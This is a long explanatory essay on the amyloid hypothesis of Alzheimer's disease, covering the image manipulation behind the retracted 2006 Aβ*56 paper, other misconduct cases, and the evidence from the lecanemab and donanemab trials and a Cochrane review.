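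Begley writes both that influential researchers "systematically thwarted" other approaches and that they were not organised. Both can be true because reviewers who never speak to one another can still regularly shut out an idea if enough of them think it is wrong. The accounts are good evidence that this happened to Itzhaki and, for a time, to Moir. They offer little evidence of a conspiracy, and they cannot show how often panels rejected good work because it was not about amyloid. To find out, someone would have to compare the scores that panels gave to amyloid and non-amyloid proposals of similar quality in the 1990s and 2000s, including rejected ones, but NIH does not publish rejected applications.

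## How was image manipulation found, and how much rested on the false results?

Scientists with other ideas had complained of harsh reviews, and since 2022 critics have also accused the field of not scrutinizing work that supported amyloid closely enough. In July 2022, *Science* published Piller's investigation of Sylvain Lesné, a neuroscientist whose most famous paper had tied memory loss to a particular oligomer. Someone appeared to have doctored images in that paper and in many others he had co-written.

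### What a western blot shows

Most of the disputed images are western blots, which show what proteins a tissue sample contains and roughly how much of each. A researcher loads samples, such as ground-up brain tissue from different mice, side by side at one end of a slab of gel, then uses an electric current to pull the proteins through it. The gel acts as a sieve, so small proteins travel farther than large ones. After moving the proteins onto a membrane, the researcher adds an antibody that sticks to the protein of interest and a tag that makes the antibody visible. The resulting image has a lane for each sample and a dark band wherever the antibody has stuck. A band's position shows the protein's size, and its darkness shows the amount.

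Biologists give these sizes in kilodaltons. One molecule of amyloid-beta weighs about 4.5 kilodaltons, so a band at 56 could be a cluster of about 12 molecules (12 × 4.5 = 54). It could also be any other protein of about that weight that the antibody sticks to.

Real bands are a little uneven, and no two should match in every bump and speckle. If two do, someone may have copied one and pasted it elsewhere, which can make a protein seem present in a sample that had none. A straight edge where the grain of the background suddenly changes suggests that someone has joined pieces of different blots. Researchers may do this, for instance to leave out irrelevant lanes, but they are supposed to mark the join. A repeated patch of background or an unnaturally smooth area may mean that someone covered up or erased a band.

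Much of the checking happens on PubPeer, a website where scientists, often under pseudonyms, point out possible errors in published papers. Some commenters compare images by eye, while others use software to raise the contrast or search for repeated areas. Elisabeth Bik, a molecular biologist who works as an image consultant, is unusually good at spotting repeats. In 2016 she and two colleagues reported that about 4% of 20,621 papers from across biomedical research, not just Alzheimer's research, contained problematic duplicated images, and that at least half of these looked deliberate.

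### The 2006 paper on Aβ\*56

By the early 2000s, many amyloid researchers suspected that oligomers, rather than plaques, did most of the harm, but nobody had shown that any particular oligomer from a brain caused memory loss. Karen Ashe, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, was well placed to look for one because she had created the mice whose memory declined as their amyloid-beta rose. These mice start having memory problems at about six months, long before plaques appear.

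Ashe hired Lesné straight from his doctorate at the University of Caen in France. As Alzforum described in 2006, he looked for a form of amyloid-beta that appeared at the same time as the first memory problems. Single molecules and clusters of three and six were already present before those problems began. Two larger clusters, apparently of nine and twelve molecules, appeared at six months. At that age, mice with more of the twelve-molecule cluster were worse at remembering where a platform was hidden in a pool of water. The researchers called this cluster Aβ\*56, pronounced "amyloid beta star 56".

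They then purified Aβ\*56 from the mice and infused it into the brains of young, healthy rats. These rats learned to find a hidden platform just as well as rats given only the carrier fluid. A day later the researchers gave another dose and took the platform away. The untreated rats searched where it had been, while the treated rats swam at random. Two weeks later, without further doses, the two groups performed equally well.

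*Nature* published the results in March 2006 as *A specific amyloid-β protein assembly in the brain impairs memory*, by Lesné, Koh and colleagues (2006). An accompanying editorial called the oligomer "a star suspect", and less than two weeks later Ashe won the Potamkin Prize, a major neuroscience award, partly for this work. She and Lesné had applied for a patent.

Some readers saw weaknesses at once. One wrote to Alzforum that the control rats should have received some other form of amyloid-beta, since researchers already knew that injecting amyloid-beta could change a rat's behaviour. Without that comparison, the experiment could not show that Aβ\*56 was special. Another, much more impressed commenter pointed out that nobody had seen such a cluster in human spinal fluid.

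Other laboratories had trouble finding Aβ\*56. Selkoe reported in two papers in 2008 that he could not detect it in human tissue or fluids. Most of those who failed published nothing, and their attempts became widely known only after Piller's article, when Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ\*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* reported them. A researcher at the Uniformed Services University described trying for about a year. Dominic Walsh, a biochemist who worked with Selkoe and later joined Biogen, had obtained detailed protocols from Ashe and held conference calls with her to find out what he was doing wrong. He eventually dismissed Aβ\*56 as an artefact, but did not suspect fraud.

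Failure to find an oligomer is weak evidence of misconduct, because oligomers are unstable and can change into other forms during purification. Ashe has given this as the reason Aβ\*56 is so hard to find. In 2019, her laboratory published two papers on how blots can mislead. In one, the laboratory suggested that bands it had earlier identified as Aβ\*56 in human spinal fluid might be fragments of APP.

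### How Schrag found the duplicated bands

Matthew Schrag, a neurologist at Vanderbilt University, came across Lesné's work while investigating simufilam, an experimental Alzheimer's drug made by Cassava Sciences. In August 2021 a lawyer paid him $18,000 to examine the research behind the drug. The lawyer's clients were short sellers, who would profit if Cassava's share price fell. That December Schrag searched PubPeer for other Alzheimer's papers he could use to refine his methods, and found comments about blots in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. According to an excerpt from Piller's book in The Transmitter, he had never heard of Lesné but noticed that his name was on every paper.

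Schrag then examined the *Nature* paper. In one blot, two sets of bands that were supposed to show different proteins looked alike. He adjusted them to the same contrast, turned the backgrounds black, coloured one set red and the other green, and overlaid them so that matching areas appeared yellow. He then calculated how closely the brightness of one set tracked that of the other, spot by spot. This measure, the correlation coefficient, is 1 for identical images. For these bands it was 0.98.

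All bands are darker in the middle than at the edges, so even unrelated ones correlate somewhat. *Science* printed another pair of bands for comparison, which differed clearly when Schrag merged them. *The amyloid Western blot* (2022), a sceptical blog post, objected that nobody had validated his way of aligning bands. It also quoted Ashe's argument that bands close together on a gel can have similar shapes. The objection is fair with regard to the correlation of 0.98, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often genuine neighbouring bands score as high.

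*Science* asked Bik and another image analyst, Jana Christopher, to examine Schrag's findings independently. They warned that some of the marks could have arisen by accident during image processing, and Schrag accepted this. But they agreed with him about many of the duplicates, and Christopher found more that he had missed. Selkoe, who had good reason to hope that oligomer research was sound, thought manipulation was the only explanation for at least 12 to 15 of the images.

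Ashe then posted parts of some of the original images on PubPeer. These lacked the cut marks Schrag had noticed in the published versions, so the marks were probably harmless. But Schrag and Selkoe thought the originals showed even more clearly that someone had copied bands from adjacent areas, a more serious sign of tampering.

Schrag and Bik identified more than 70 suspect images in more than 20 of Lesné's papers, ten of which concerned Aβ\*56. A former junior scientist in Lesné's laboratory told Piller that several people there ran experiments, but that Lesné prepared all the images for the papers they wrote together. Schrag spot-checked papers that Ashe had written without Lesné and found nothing wrong. Lesné did not respond to Piller's requests for comment.

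### Eighteen years to a retraction

Ashe at first wanted to correct the *Nature* paper, but by her account the journal refused, which left retraction as the only option. In *Science*'s report *Researchers plan to retract landmark Alzheimer’s paper containing doctored images*, she accepted that several figures contained manipulations, said she had not known about them until 2022, and took ultimate responsibility as senior author. *Nature* retracted the paper on 24 June 2024. Its *Retraction Note* (2024) cites "splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool". Six authors agreed with the retraction, Lesné disagreed, and one did not reply.

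The retraction came 18 years after publication. For nearly 16 of those years, nobody had given *Nature* evidence about the images. After Schrag did so in early 2022, the journal took about two and a half years to retract the paper. It published a warning in July 2022, days after *Science* asked about the paper.

In 2022 Piller reported that Lesné and Ashe had reused an image from the *Nature* paper in another paper five years later. *Neurobiology of Aging* retracted *Cognitive effects of cell-derived and synthetically-derived Aβ oligomers*, a 2011 paper by Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, because one of its figures duplicated one in the *Nature* paper. Ars Technica's *What's the deal with Alzheimer's disease and amyloid?* (2026) dates this retraction to the end of March 2026. The case was simpler than Cassava's, because anyone could have checked the duplication by comparing the two published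 papers, but the retraction took longer. *PLOS ONE* retracted five papers connected with Cassava's research in April 2022, within about eight months of Schrag's first reports on that work.

The earliest known suspicion of Lesné predates the *Nature* paper. Towards the end of Lesné's time in Caen, the cell biologist Denis Vivien thought some images Lesné had supplied for a joint paper looked dubious. Vivien asked students to repeat the experiments, and they could not. He withdrew the paper before publication and broke off contact with Lesné. Lesné denied wrongdoing, and Vivien had no firm proof, so he had little to report publicly and Lesné could move to Minnesota without the suspicion following him.

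Once Schrag complained, each institution had a reason to wait for another. Journal editors cannot search a laboratory's computers, so they usually ask the university to investigate. NIH sends credible complaints to the federal Office of Research Integrity, which can ask the same university to investigate and then reviews its findings. This process can take years and stays confidential unless there is an official finding of misconduct. In May 2022, four months after Schrag sent his concerns to NIH, the agency awarded Lesné a new research grant of up to five years. The grant's programme officer, Austin Yang, was a co-author of the *Nature* paper.

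The University of Minnesota began its inquiry in June 2022. It later told *Nature* that it had reviewed two of the paper's images and found no misconduct, but did not mention the other disputed images. Bik asked *Science*, "How is manipulating figures not misconduct?" Under US rules, falsifying results counts as misconduct only if a person did it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so investigators can accept that someone doctored a figure and still find no misconduct if they cannot prove who did it or why. That may be what happened here, since the researchers could no longer verify the data from their records. But Bik was right that a university has money and a reputation to protect when it investigates its own staff, and she wants independent bodies to investigate instead.

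In February 2025 the university confirmed that Lesné would resign from 1 March but gave no reason. It had also written to journals about four more of his papers, recommending retraction "where appropriate", according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer’s researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025). A later opinion piece in the same newspaper, *Reflecting on yet another year of scientific fraud*, complained that the inquiry had taken two and a half years and produced recommendations on only four of about 20 suspect papers.

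### Is there such a thing as Aβ\*56?

Ashe maintains that the manipulation did not change the paper's conclusions, and a doctored image does not prove that a finding is false. Three months before the retraction, her laboratory published *Aβ\*56 is a stable oligomer that impairs memory function in mice*, in which Liu, Lapcinski and colleagues (2024) looked for Aβ\*56 again using different antibodies. They found a band at about 56 kilodaltons in none of the youngest mice, 30% of those aged 6 to 11 months, and all of those over 20 months. Injecting the purified material into healthy mice impaired their memory.

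Donna Wilcock, a neuroscientist who edits the journal *Alzheimer's & Dementia*, told *Science* that it was "an overstatement" to call this a replication, and Schrag disputed it in detail on PubPeer. The oligomer in the new paper also behaves differently. In 2006 its level held steady after six months of age, as the mice's memory did for a time, which was one reason for singling it out. In 2024 its level rose with age, and the oldest mice had 3.6 times as much as those aged 6 to 11 months. Urea, a chemical that pulls proteins apart, broke up the oligomer in 2024 but not in 2006. Different methods could explain these differences, but the new results do not simply confirm the old ones.

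Liu, Lapcinski and Ashe (2025), in *Amyloid‐ß oligomer Aß\*56 is associated with Alzheimer’s dementia independently of amyloid pathology*, compared brain tissue from people with dementia, mild impairment and normal cognition, with about 20 people in each group. The groups had similar amounts of plaque, but the people with dementia had more Aβ\*56. This would be an important result if other laboratories could reproduce it. A few have reported bands of about the right size, for example in the brains of beagles and in people's nasal fluid, but many experienced groups have looked for Aβ\*56 and not found it. Aβ\*56 may exist, but the evidence does not justify the importance that the *Nature* paper gave it.

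### Other researchers under suspicion

The research behind simufilam, which Schrag had originally set out to investigate, had more direct consequences for patients. Hoau-Yan Wang, a neuroscientist at the City University of New York (CUNY), had worked with Cassava for 15 years. The company's theory was that a protein called filamin A becomes misfolded in Alzheimer's disease and helps amyloid-beta damage neurons, and that simufilam restores the protein's shape. Few people outside Cassava's circle held this theory, and the drug was not meant to clear amyloid plaques.

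In August 2021 Schrag sent NIH reports on 34 papers by scientists linked to Cassava. The company denied the allegations. A petition to the FDA that drew on his analysis sought a pause in two Phase 3 trials of simufilam. The agency declined in February 2022, saying that a petition was the wrong way to intervene. A CUNY committee later severely criticised Wang for failing to keep or produce original data. Without those records, the committee could not determine whether he had fabricated data.

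In June 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Wang on charges of defrauding NIH of about $16 million in grants. He pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025 before trial. Cassava had meanwhile agreed to pay $40 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had misled investors about an earlier clinical trial. The company neither admitted nor denied the charges.

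The first of the two Phase 3 trials reported in November 2024. Among its 804 patients, those who took simufilam showed no significant difference in cognition or daily function after a year from those who took a placebo. Cassava stopped the second trial, which had enrolled about 1,100 people, and its data also showed no benefit. The company then gave up on simufilam for Alzheimer's disease. About 1,900 people had joined the trials, and Schrag had worried from the start that volunteers were taking risks with no chance of benefit.

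Wang also co-wrote a 2012 paper that linked Alzheimer's disease to insulin resistance and has more than 1,500 citations. Schrag told Piller that it had started a field of research on Alzheimer's as "diabetes of the brain". The journal's editor examined high-resolution versions of some of the images that Schrag questioned and could not corroborate his concerns. But if Schrag was right, a theory that many people saw as an alternative to the amyloid hypothesis also owed some of its popularity to unreliable work.

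Eliezer Masliah had far more influence over other people's research. From 2016 he ran the National Institute on Aging's neuroscience division, which had an annual budget of about $2.6 billion. In September 2024 *Science* reported on a dossier by Schrag, Bik and others that questioned 132 of his papers from 1997 to 2023. Eleven neuroscientists reviewed it for the journal and agreed that carelessness could not reasonably explain most of the problems, according to a passage reprinted in the forum thread *Critical elements of leading Alzheimer’s study possibly fraudulent*. On the day of the report, NIH announced that it had found misconduct by Masliah in two papers and that he no longer led the division.

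Some of Masliah's suspect papers concerned amyloid, but many were about alpha-synuclein, a protein that clumps in Parkinson's disease. These had helped to justify trials of prasinezumab, an antibody against alpha-synuclein. Masliah also co-authored the 1991 study that found memory loss correlated more closely with synapse loss than with plaques, but that paper was not in the dossier.

Berislav Zlokovic of the University of Southern California is best known for the idea that leaky blood vessels contribute to dementia, although he has also studied how amyloid-beta crosses from the blood into the brain. In November 2023 *Science* reported apparent image manipulation in dozens of his papers. Some of those papers supported a stroke drug that NIH was about to test in 1,400 patients, and the agency paused the trial. The university put him on leave in 2024.

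Jun Tan, formerly of the University of South Florida, worked much closer to the amyloid mainstream. Retraction Watch's *Journal to retract Alzheimer's study after investigation finds misconduct* (2025) reports that Piller, in his book, questions images in 15 of Tan's studies, many of them on amyloid-beta in animals. A journal had already retracted one of Tan's papers from 2017, after the university found duplicated images. The book includes questioned papers by several dozen Alzheimer's researchers, including Tan.

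These cases involved suspect work on both amyloid and rival theories. Lesné and Tan worked on amyloid-beta, but the other three also had suspect work on insulin, blood vessels or alpha-synuclein. Schrag has argued that some believers in amyloid are too uncritical of results that seem to support it. That may well be true, but people who preferred other theories cited the insulin paper just as freely.

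### Did false results steer the field?

*How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, an excerpt from Piller's 2025 book *Doctored*, describes fabricated data as "instrumental to keeping the amyloid hypothesis supreme at the expense of other possible solutions". This implies that other theories would have had a significantly better chance without the false results, which is a stronger claim than that fraud wasted money.

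Selkoe and Cummings disagreed in a 2022 letter to *Science*, which the campaign group UsAgainstAlzheimer's reprinted as *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*. They wrote that by 2008 researchers had been unable to replicate the finding, that "the field policed itself", and that the *Nature* paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the amyloid hypothesis. Both have competing interests. Selkoe is a director of Prothena, which develops drugs of this kind, and Cummings had advised about 30 companies, including Cassava.

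The dates of the drug programmes support them on the main point. The drugs in the table represent the main ways of attacking amyloid, and each grew out of work that began before Aβ\*56 was reported.

| Drug | Target | Earlier work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| AN1792 | Amyloid-beta in general | Vaccination of mice; first patients in 2000 |
| Verubecestat | Beta-secretase | Discovery of the enzyme in 1999 |
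| Solanezumab | Single amyloid-beta molecules | Tests of a similar antibody in mice, published in 2001 |
| Lecanemab | Protofibrils, which are large soluble clusters | The Arctic mutation in APP, reported in 2001 |
| Sabirnetug | Oligomers of many sizes | Oligomers made in the laboratory, described in 1998 |

Lars Lannfelt, whose laboratory at Uppsala University developed the mouse antibody that became lecanemab, told Alzforum that in 2006 he had thought it "highly unlikely" that a single oligomer was to blame. He started from the Arctic mutation, a change in APP that makes amyloid-beta form soluble clusters unusually easily. Acumen said it had not used Aβ\*56 to develop its antibody sabirnetug, which has since failed in a trial. Two other important antibodies came later, but aducanumab derives from antibodies in healthy old people, and donanemab targets a modified form of amyloid-beta in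 plaques.

Ashe has given different accounts of her work's influence. In 2022 she told Alzforum that it was "simply untrue" that the *Nature* paper had ignited or fuelled the pursuit of amyloid drugs, and she attributed that pursuit to genetics and to mouse research in many laboratories. Two years later, Liu and colleagues, with Ashe as senior author, wrote that the discovery had "spurred the development of new, oligomer-specific, therapeutic antibodies". The two statements do not quite contradict each other, since the second concerns only one kind of antibody. But the histories of lecanemab and sabirnetug do not support the second statement, and scientists often exaggerate the influence of their work when introducing a new paper.

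If anything, the *Nature* paper was an argument against the drugs that received most of the money after 2006. If a soluble oligomer causes memory loss before plaques appear, a company has less reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on removing plaques. Ashe has said for more than 20 years that drugs aimed at plaques would probably not work.

The paper may also have helped the hypothesis by making its failures easier to explain. When a plaque drug failed, supporters could answer that it had targeted the wrong form of amyloid, and the rat experiment seemed to show what the right form was. Südhof told Piller that the paper gave the hypothesis an "important boost" at a time of rising doubts. In 2022 Ashe still hoped that Aβ\*56 would explain why amyloid treatments "may yet work" despite the failures. But supporters could have given the same answer without the paper. Charles Glabe, a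 coauthor, recalled that researchers turned to oligomers because the genetics pointed to amyloid-beta but plaques matched symptoms poorly. They reasoned that some other form had to be responsible, and oligomers "won by default". Glabe said that explanations "born of necessity" are "always suspicious".

### Citations and money

By 2022, about 2,300 papers had cited the *Nature* paper. Only four other basic research papers on Alzheimer's published since 2006 had been cited more. It averaged about 140 citations a year, roughly half the rate of Hardy and Higgins's 1992 paper. When it was retracted, it had nearly 2,500 citations, the most of any retracted paper at that time.

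These numbers are hard to reconcile with the statement by Selkoe and Cummings that Aβ\*56 "rapidly became history". Selkoe had cited the paper at least 13 times. *Alzheimer's disease: synaptic dysfunction and Aβ*, a 2009 review that appeared the year after he published his failed attempts, still treated the rat experiment as proof that a soluble form of amyloid-beta could disrupt the brain. In 2020 another review, *The Toxicity and Polymorphism of β-Amyloid Oligomers*, presented Aβ\*56 as toxic to neurons and described its supposed rise in human brains after the age of 40.

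Yet only a handful of groups outside Minnesota reported detecting the oligomer, so most of the papers that cited the finding cannot have been building on it in the laboratory. They probably cited it as one of several references for the general statement that oligomers harm memory, and most of those statements would have had enough support without it. Becky Carlyle, an Oxford neurobiologist who entered the field in 2017, told Samorodnitsky that she had never heard of the oligomer before the scandal.

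By Piller's figures, NIH support for projects labelled with "amyloid", "oligomer" and "Alzheimer's" rose from almost nothing in 2006 to $287 million in 2021, and experts told him that Lesné and Ashe had helped start this growth. That equals about 18% of the $1.6 billion that NIH spent on projects mentioning amyloid a year later. But NIH's whole dementia budget grew very fast in those years, so most kinds of Alzheimer's research would show a steep rise. Oligomer research had also begun well before the *Nature* paper. The three scientists who proposed in 1998 that oligomers cause the damage, and who later founded Acumen, count more than 5,000 articles on oligomers since that year. The ten suspect papers on Aβ\*56 are a tiny part of that literature, though one was very famous.

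The search for Aβ\*56 also used up researchers' time. Two researchers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf told Alzforum that reviewers had repeatedly asked them to demonstrate Aβ\*56 in their samples, which they never managed to do clearly. They were surprised to read in 2022 that so many colleagues had doubted it all along. A scientist at University College London remembered people talking at conferences about their failure to reproduce such results. This informal policing helped well-connected researchers, who knew whom to ask. Those who only read the journals had two papers by Selkoe to weigh against a celebrated discovery, and a young scientist could easily lose a year pursuing it.

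Journals are partly responsible, since they have little interest in failed replications, and scientists are reluctant to contradict a famous colleague. The most visible challenge came from Selkoe, a leading supporter of the amyloid hypothesis and of oligomers. This counts against the idea that believers in amyloid protected the result because it suited them. Selkoe had a rival candidate, a cluster of two amyloid-beta molecules, and the competition exposed a weakness that a shared belief in amyloid might have hidden.

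The order of events is the main problem for Piller's larger claim. Neve was advised in the 1990s to find a pro-amyloid collaborator, and the Alzheimer's Association's reviewers rejected Itzhaki's application in 2004. A paper published in 2006 could not have kept those scientists from getting money. By then, inherited mutations and mouse models already supported the hypothesis, and several drugs based on it were in development. False results cannot explain how the hypothesis became dominant, though they may have helped it stay dominant after 2006.

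Piller's case is stronger if it rests on all of the questioned papers rather than on Aβ\*56. Dozens of unreliable studies could make a theory look better supported than it is, even if no single one matters much. Beth Stutzmann, a neuroscientist at Rosalind Franklin University, wrote to Alzforum that false data supporting amyloid make it harder to fund other hypotheses. To measure the effect, someone would have to set aside the suspect papers and see which conclusions changed. Conclusions about how amyloid-beta injures synapses and memory in animals are most at risk, because much of the evidence consists of blots and stained tissue from a few laboratories. The evidence that certain mutations cause early Alzheimer's disease is much more secure, because many independent groups have found these mutations by sequencing the DNA of affected families.

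## Do the antibodies approved since 2023 show that the hypothesis was right?

The best recent evidence for the amyloid hypothesis comes from two large randomised trials rather than from laboratory blots. One tested lecanemab, made by Eisai and Biogen, which the FDA gave full approval in July 2023. The other tested donanemab, made by Eli Lilly, which the FDA approved a year later. Both antibodies remove most of the plaque from patients' brains, and in both trials treated patients declined more slowly than those on placebo.

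Whether these results show that the hypothesis was right depends on what people take it to mean. It may mean only that amyloid is a cause of Alzheimer's disease, so less amyloid would lead to less disease. It may mean that amyloid is the main cause, so removing it early enough would prevent nearly all cases. Or it may include the practical claim that removing amyloid is a good treatment for people who already have symptoms. People on both sides often argue as if evidence on one of these claims settled the others.

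### The two trials

In the lecanemab trial, CLARITY AD, researchers randomly assigned 1,795 people to infusions of the drug or a placebo every two weeks for 18 months. All had confirmed amyloid and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Among treated patients who had scans, plaque fell from about 78 to 23 centiloids, roughly the threshold for a negative scan.

Lilly's trial of donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, enrolled 1,736 similar patients and gave them infusions every four weeks. When a scan showed that a patient's plaque had gone, the researchers switched the patient to placebo without telling them. By 18 months, about three-quarters of the treated patients had fallen below 24 centiloids. The researchers also scanned everyone for tau and planned a separate analysis of the 1,182 patients who had low or medium amounts of it.

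| Change on the CDR-SB over about 18 months | Lecanemab | Donanemab, all patients | Donanemab, low or medium tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points | 1.88 points |
| Worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points | 1.20 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| Slowing of decline | 27% | 29% | 36% |

Lilly used a different main measure, the Integrated Alzheimer's Disease Rating Scale (iADRS), which combines thinking and daily function on a 144-point scale. Donanemab slowed decline on this scale by 35% in patients with less tau, the figure people usually quote, and by 22% in all patients.

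The iADRS results suggest that earlier treatment works better, and supporters often cite the higher percentage slowing among patients with less tau as evidence of this. On the CDR-SB, though, the drug reduced decline by about 0.7 points in both columns. The percentage is higher for patients with less tau mostly because those on placebo declined more slowly, so the same reduction is a larger share of their decline.

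The main harm was ARIA (amyloid-related imaging abnormalities), which includes brain swelling. *Roche Unveils PrevenTRON, a Phase 3 Prevention Trial of Trontinemab* (Meglio, 2026) gives the rate of swelling as 13% for lecanemab and 24% for donanemab. On placebo it was about 2%. Most cases showed up only on scans, but about 3% of all patients on lecanemab and 6% on donanemab had symptoms. Three people in the donanemab trial died after serious ARIA. The risk was highest in people with two copies of ApoE4, of whom about a third had swelling on lecanemab and two-fifths on donanemab. ApoE4 also raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, so the people most likely to get the disease are also the most likely to be harmed by these drugs. European regulators approved both drugs only for patients with one copy or none.

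Side effects can also reveal to patients which treatment they are getting. About a quarter of those on lecanemab reacted to the infusions, compared with 7% on placebo. The CDR-SB relies on interviews with the patient and a relative, so hope among those who guessed the treatment was lecanemab could have improved the scores a little. When the researchers excluded scores recorded after an episode of ARIA, the result for lecanemab hardly changed. This bias probably explains little of the benefit, but the benefit is small enough that even a slight bias would matter.

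### Half a point out of 18, or out of one and a half

Patients on lecanemab declined by 0.45 points less than the placebo group, which lost 1.66 points. That difference is 27% of the placebo group's decline, but a sceptic would cite it as 2.5% of the 18-point scale.

Schneider-Joseph considers the sceptic's comparison misleading. Patients in these trials started about 3 points from a perfect score and lost only about 1.5 more on placebo, so a drug that halted the disease could have saved them only about 1.5 points. This is correct, and it means that whether a drug passes a common test of meaningful benefit depends partly on how long the trial lasts. Clinicians generally regard a one-point difference on the CDR-SB as highly meaningful, according to pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026). A drug would have had to slow decline by 60% to make that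 difference in CLARITY AD. If patients kept declining at the same rate for three years, slowing it by 30% would be enough.

Still, the half-point difference matters more to a patient than the percentage. At the mild end of the scale, raters score each of the six areas in steps of half a point, so 0.5 might be the difference between no trouble with hobbies and slight trouble, which many families would not notice. The average could also hide a minority who benefited a good deal and a majority who did not benefit at all. The trial cannot show whether this happened, because nobody knows how any one treated patient would have done on placebo.

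The result can also be expressed as a delay. If decline is steady, the placebo group worsened by 1.21 points in about 13 months and the lecanemab group took 18 months to worsen by the same amount, so the drug delayed decline by about five months.

The most important question, which Schneider-Joseph calls the crux, is whether the effect of lecanemab lasts. If the drug goes on slowing decline by 27%, the gap between treated and untreated patients will be about 0.9 points after three years and 1.8 after six, and a stage of the disease that would have lasted three years will last just over four. If it instead provides a single delay of five months, the gap will still be only 0.45 points after six years. Schneider-Joseph thinks early signs from follow-up studies favour a lasting effect.

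The longest follow-up so far came out in November 2026. Pharmaphorum reported that Eisai and Biogen found that people who had taken lecanemab continuously for five years had a 36% lower risk of progressing to the next stage of the disease than people in earlier observational studies. This is consistent with a lasting effect, but there was no placebo group after the first 18 months, because the companies then offered lecanemab to everyone. Patients still having regular infusions after five years are also those who tolerated the drug, stayed fairly well and had someone to bring them to a clinic, so they might have done better than average without treatment.

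### The Cochrane review

In April 2026 Francesco Nonino, a neurologist in Bologna, and ten colleagues published a much harsher assessment for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. They combined 17 trials, all funded by the drugs' makers, with 20,342 participants in total. *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* reports that after 18 months the antibodies probably made little or no difference to memory and thinking, and perhaps none to the severity of dementia. Any effect on daily function was "small at best". Brain swelling affected 119 of every 1,000 people on an antibody, compared with 12 on placebo, though the reviewers found no increase in deaths.

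They concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to be associated with a meaningful benefit and that future research should pursue other mechanisms. Nonino said in Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* that the evidence suggested "these drugs make no meaningful difference to patients".

The obvious objection is that the review pooled very different drugs. The reviewers set out to assess nine antibodies, including bapineuzumab, solanezumab, crenezumab and gantenerumab, which had already failed and which cleared plaque poorly or not at all. The lecanemab and donanemab trials, CLARITY AD and TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, had 3,531 participants between them, about 17% of the review's total. If these two drugs improved CDR-SB scores by an average of 0.57 points, all the others did nothing, and every participant counted equally, the pooled benefit would be only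 about 0.1 points. That average would not describe any of the drugs, so it would not help a doctor decide whether to prescribe donanemab.

But the reviewers' verdict on the size of the benefit does not depend much on pooling. They compared the effects with published thresholds for the smallest difference that matters to patients. If the threshold is one point on the CDR-SB, lecanemab and donanemab each fall short. Anyone who rejects the verdict has to dispute the threshold, and there are fair grounds for doing so. Researchers usually derive such thresholds from changes that doctors notice in individual patients, whereas the trials measured a difference between group averages. An average difference of 0.45 could mean that 45% of patients benefited by a full point and the rest not at all.

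Pooling is a bigger problem for the reviewers' other conclusion. Edo Richard, the senior author, cited an "absence of correlation between amyloid removal and clinical benefit". Finding such a correlation requires comparing drugs that removed a lot of amyloid with drugs that removed little, and averaging them together hides the difference. Solanezumab left plaque growing and had no clear effect. Gantenerumab removed some, and its two final trials showed differences of about 0.2 and 0.3 points, too small to be statistically significant. Lecanemab and donanemab removed more and helped more. Aducanumab fits the pattern in one of its trials but not the other. This is a rough ordering of a few drugs, tested on different patients for different lengths of time, but it is what one would expect if removing plaque helps a little.

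The reviewers have a reasonable case that anti-amyloid antibodies are a poor treatment for people with symptoms, but a much weaker case that amyloid is the wrong target. Patients and doctors can reasonably disagree about the treatment. A 65-year-old with mild symptoms and no ApoE4 may decide that delaying decline by some months, perhaps more over time, is worth regular infusions, repeated scans and a small risk of a dangerous bleed. For someone with two copies of the variant, the treatment is a bad choice.

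### Amyloid, then tau, then the death of neurons

The most defensible version of the hypothesis today gives amyloid a narrower role than Hardy and Higgins did in 1992. As Schneider-Joseph describes it, amyloid worsens tau pathology, and tau pathology kills neurons.

Amyloid builds up for about 15 years or more without causing obvious symptoms. Most people develop some tau tangles as they age, whether or not they have amyloid. By middle age the tangles have usually reached the parts of the brain that form memories, where they tend to stay few and do little harm. Once amyloid becomes severe enough, the tangles multiply and spread to the rest of the cortex. Neurons die where the tangles are, and patients lose the abilities that depended on those regions, usually starting with memory. By then tau seems able to spread independently of amyloid.

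This sequence explains the poor match between plaques and symptoms, which was a problem for earlier versions of the hypothesis. It also explains why the antibodies help only modestly, since doctors give them to people whose tau is already spreading.

Schneider-Joseph also argues that amyloid comes first in the common form of Alzheimer's, as mutations show it does in the rare inherited form. Tau can misfold in at least eight ways in human diseases, but it takes the same shape in both forms of Alzheimer's. In both, amyloid first appears in the same brain networks, tau first reaches the cortex in the same area, and symptoms follow much the same course. He compares the two forms to two robberies carried out hours apart in the same peculiar way. If a camera caught the culprit in one, the same person probably committed the other.

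The comparison is good, but the shape of tau is weaker evidence than it looks. As he notes, the tangles of ordinary ageing have the same shape and can form without amyloid. The spread of tau after amyloid has built up is a more distinctive similarity between the two diseases.

Besides the harmful mutations and the protective A673T variant, the genetic evidence includes the case of a Colombian woman with a presenilin mutation that usually causes impairment by the mid-forties. Scans showed very heavy amyloid, yet she had little tau and stayed well until her seventies. She also had two copies of a rare ApoE variant called Christchurch, which many researchers think blocked the step from amyloid to tau. Her case supports the proposed order of amyloid, then tau, then dementia, since holding back tau apparently held back the dementia. It also shows that a brain can tolerate severe amyloid for decades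 if something else is different.

There is even some evidence of amyloid spreading from one person to another. Until the 1980s, doctors treated some children with growth hormone taken from the pituitary glands of corpses, and researchers later found amyloid-beta in certain batches. In 2024 a London group described eight people who had received this hormone, five of whom had developed symptoms of dementia between the ages of 38 and 55. Schneider-Joseph cites these cases, though he wrongly describes the treatment as an injection of brain matter into the brain. The cases are suggestive but few, and some of the patients had other conditions that could have harmed their thinking.

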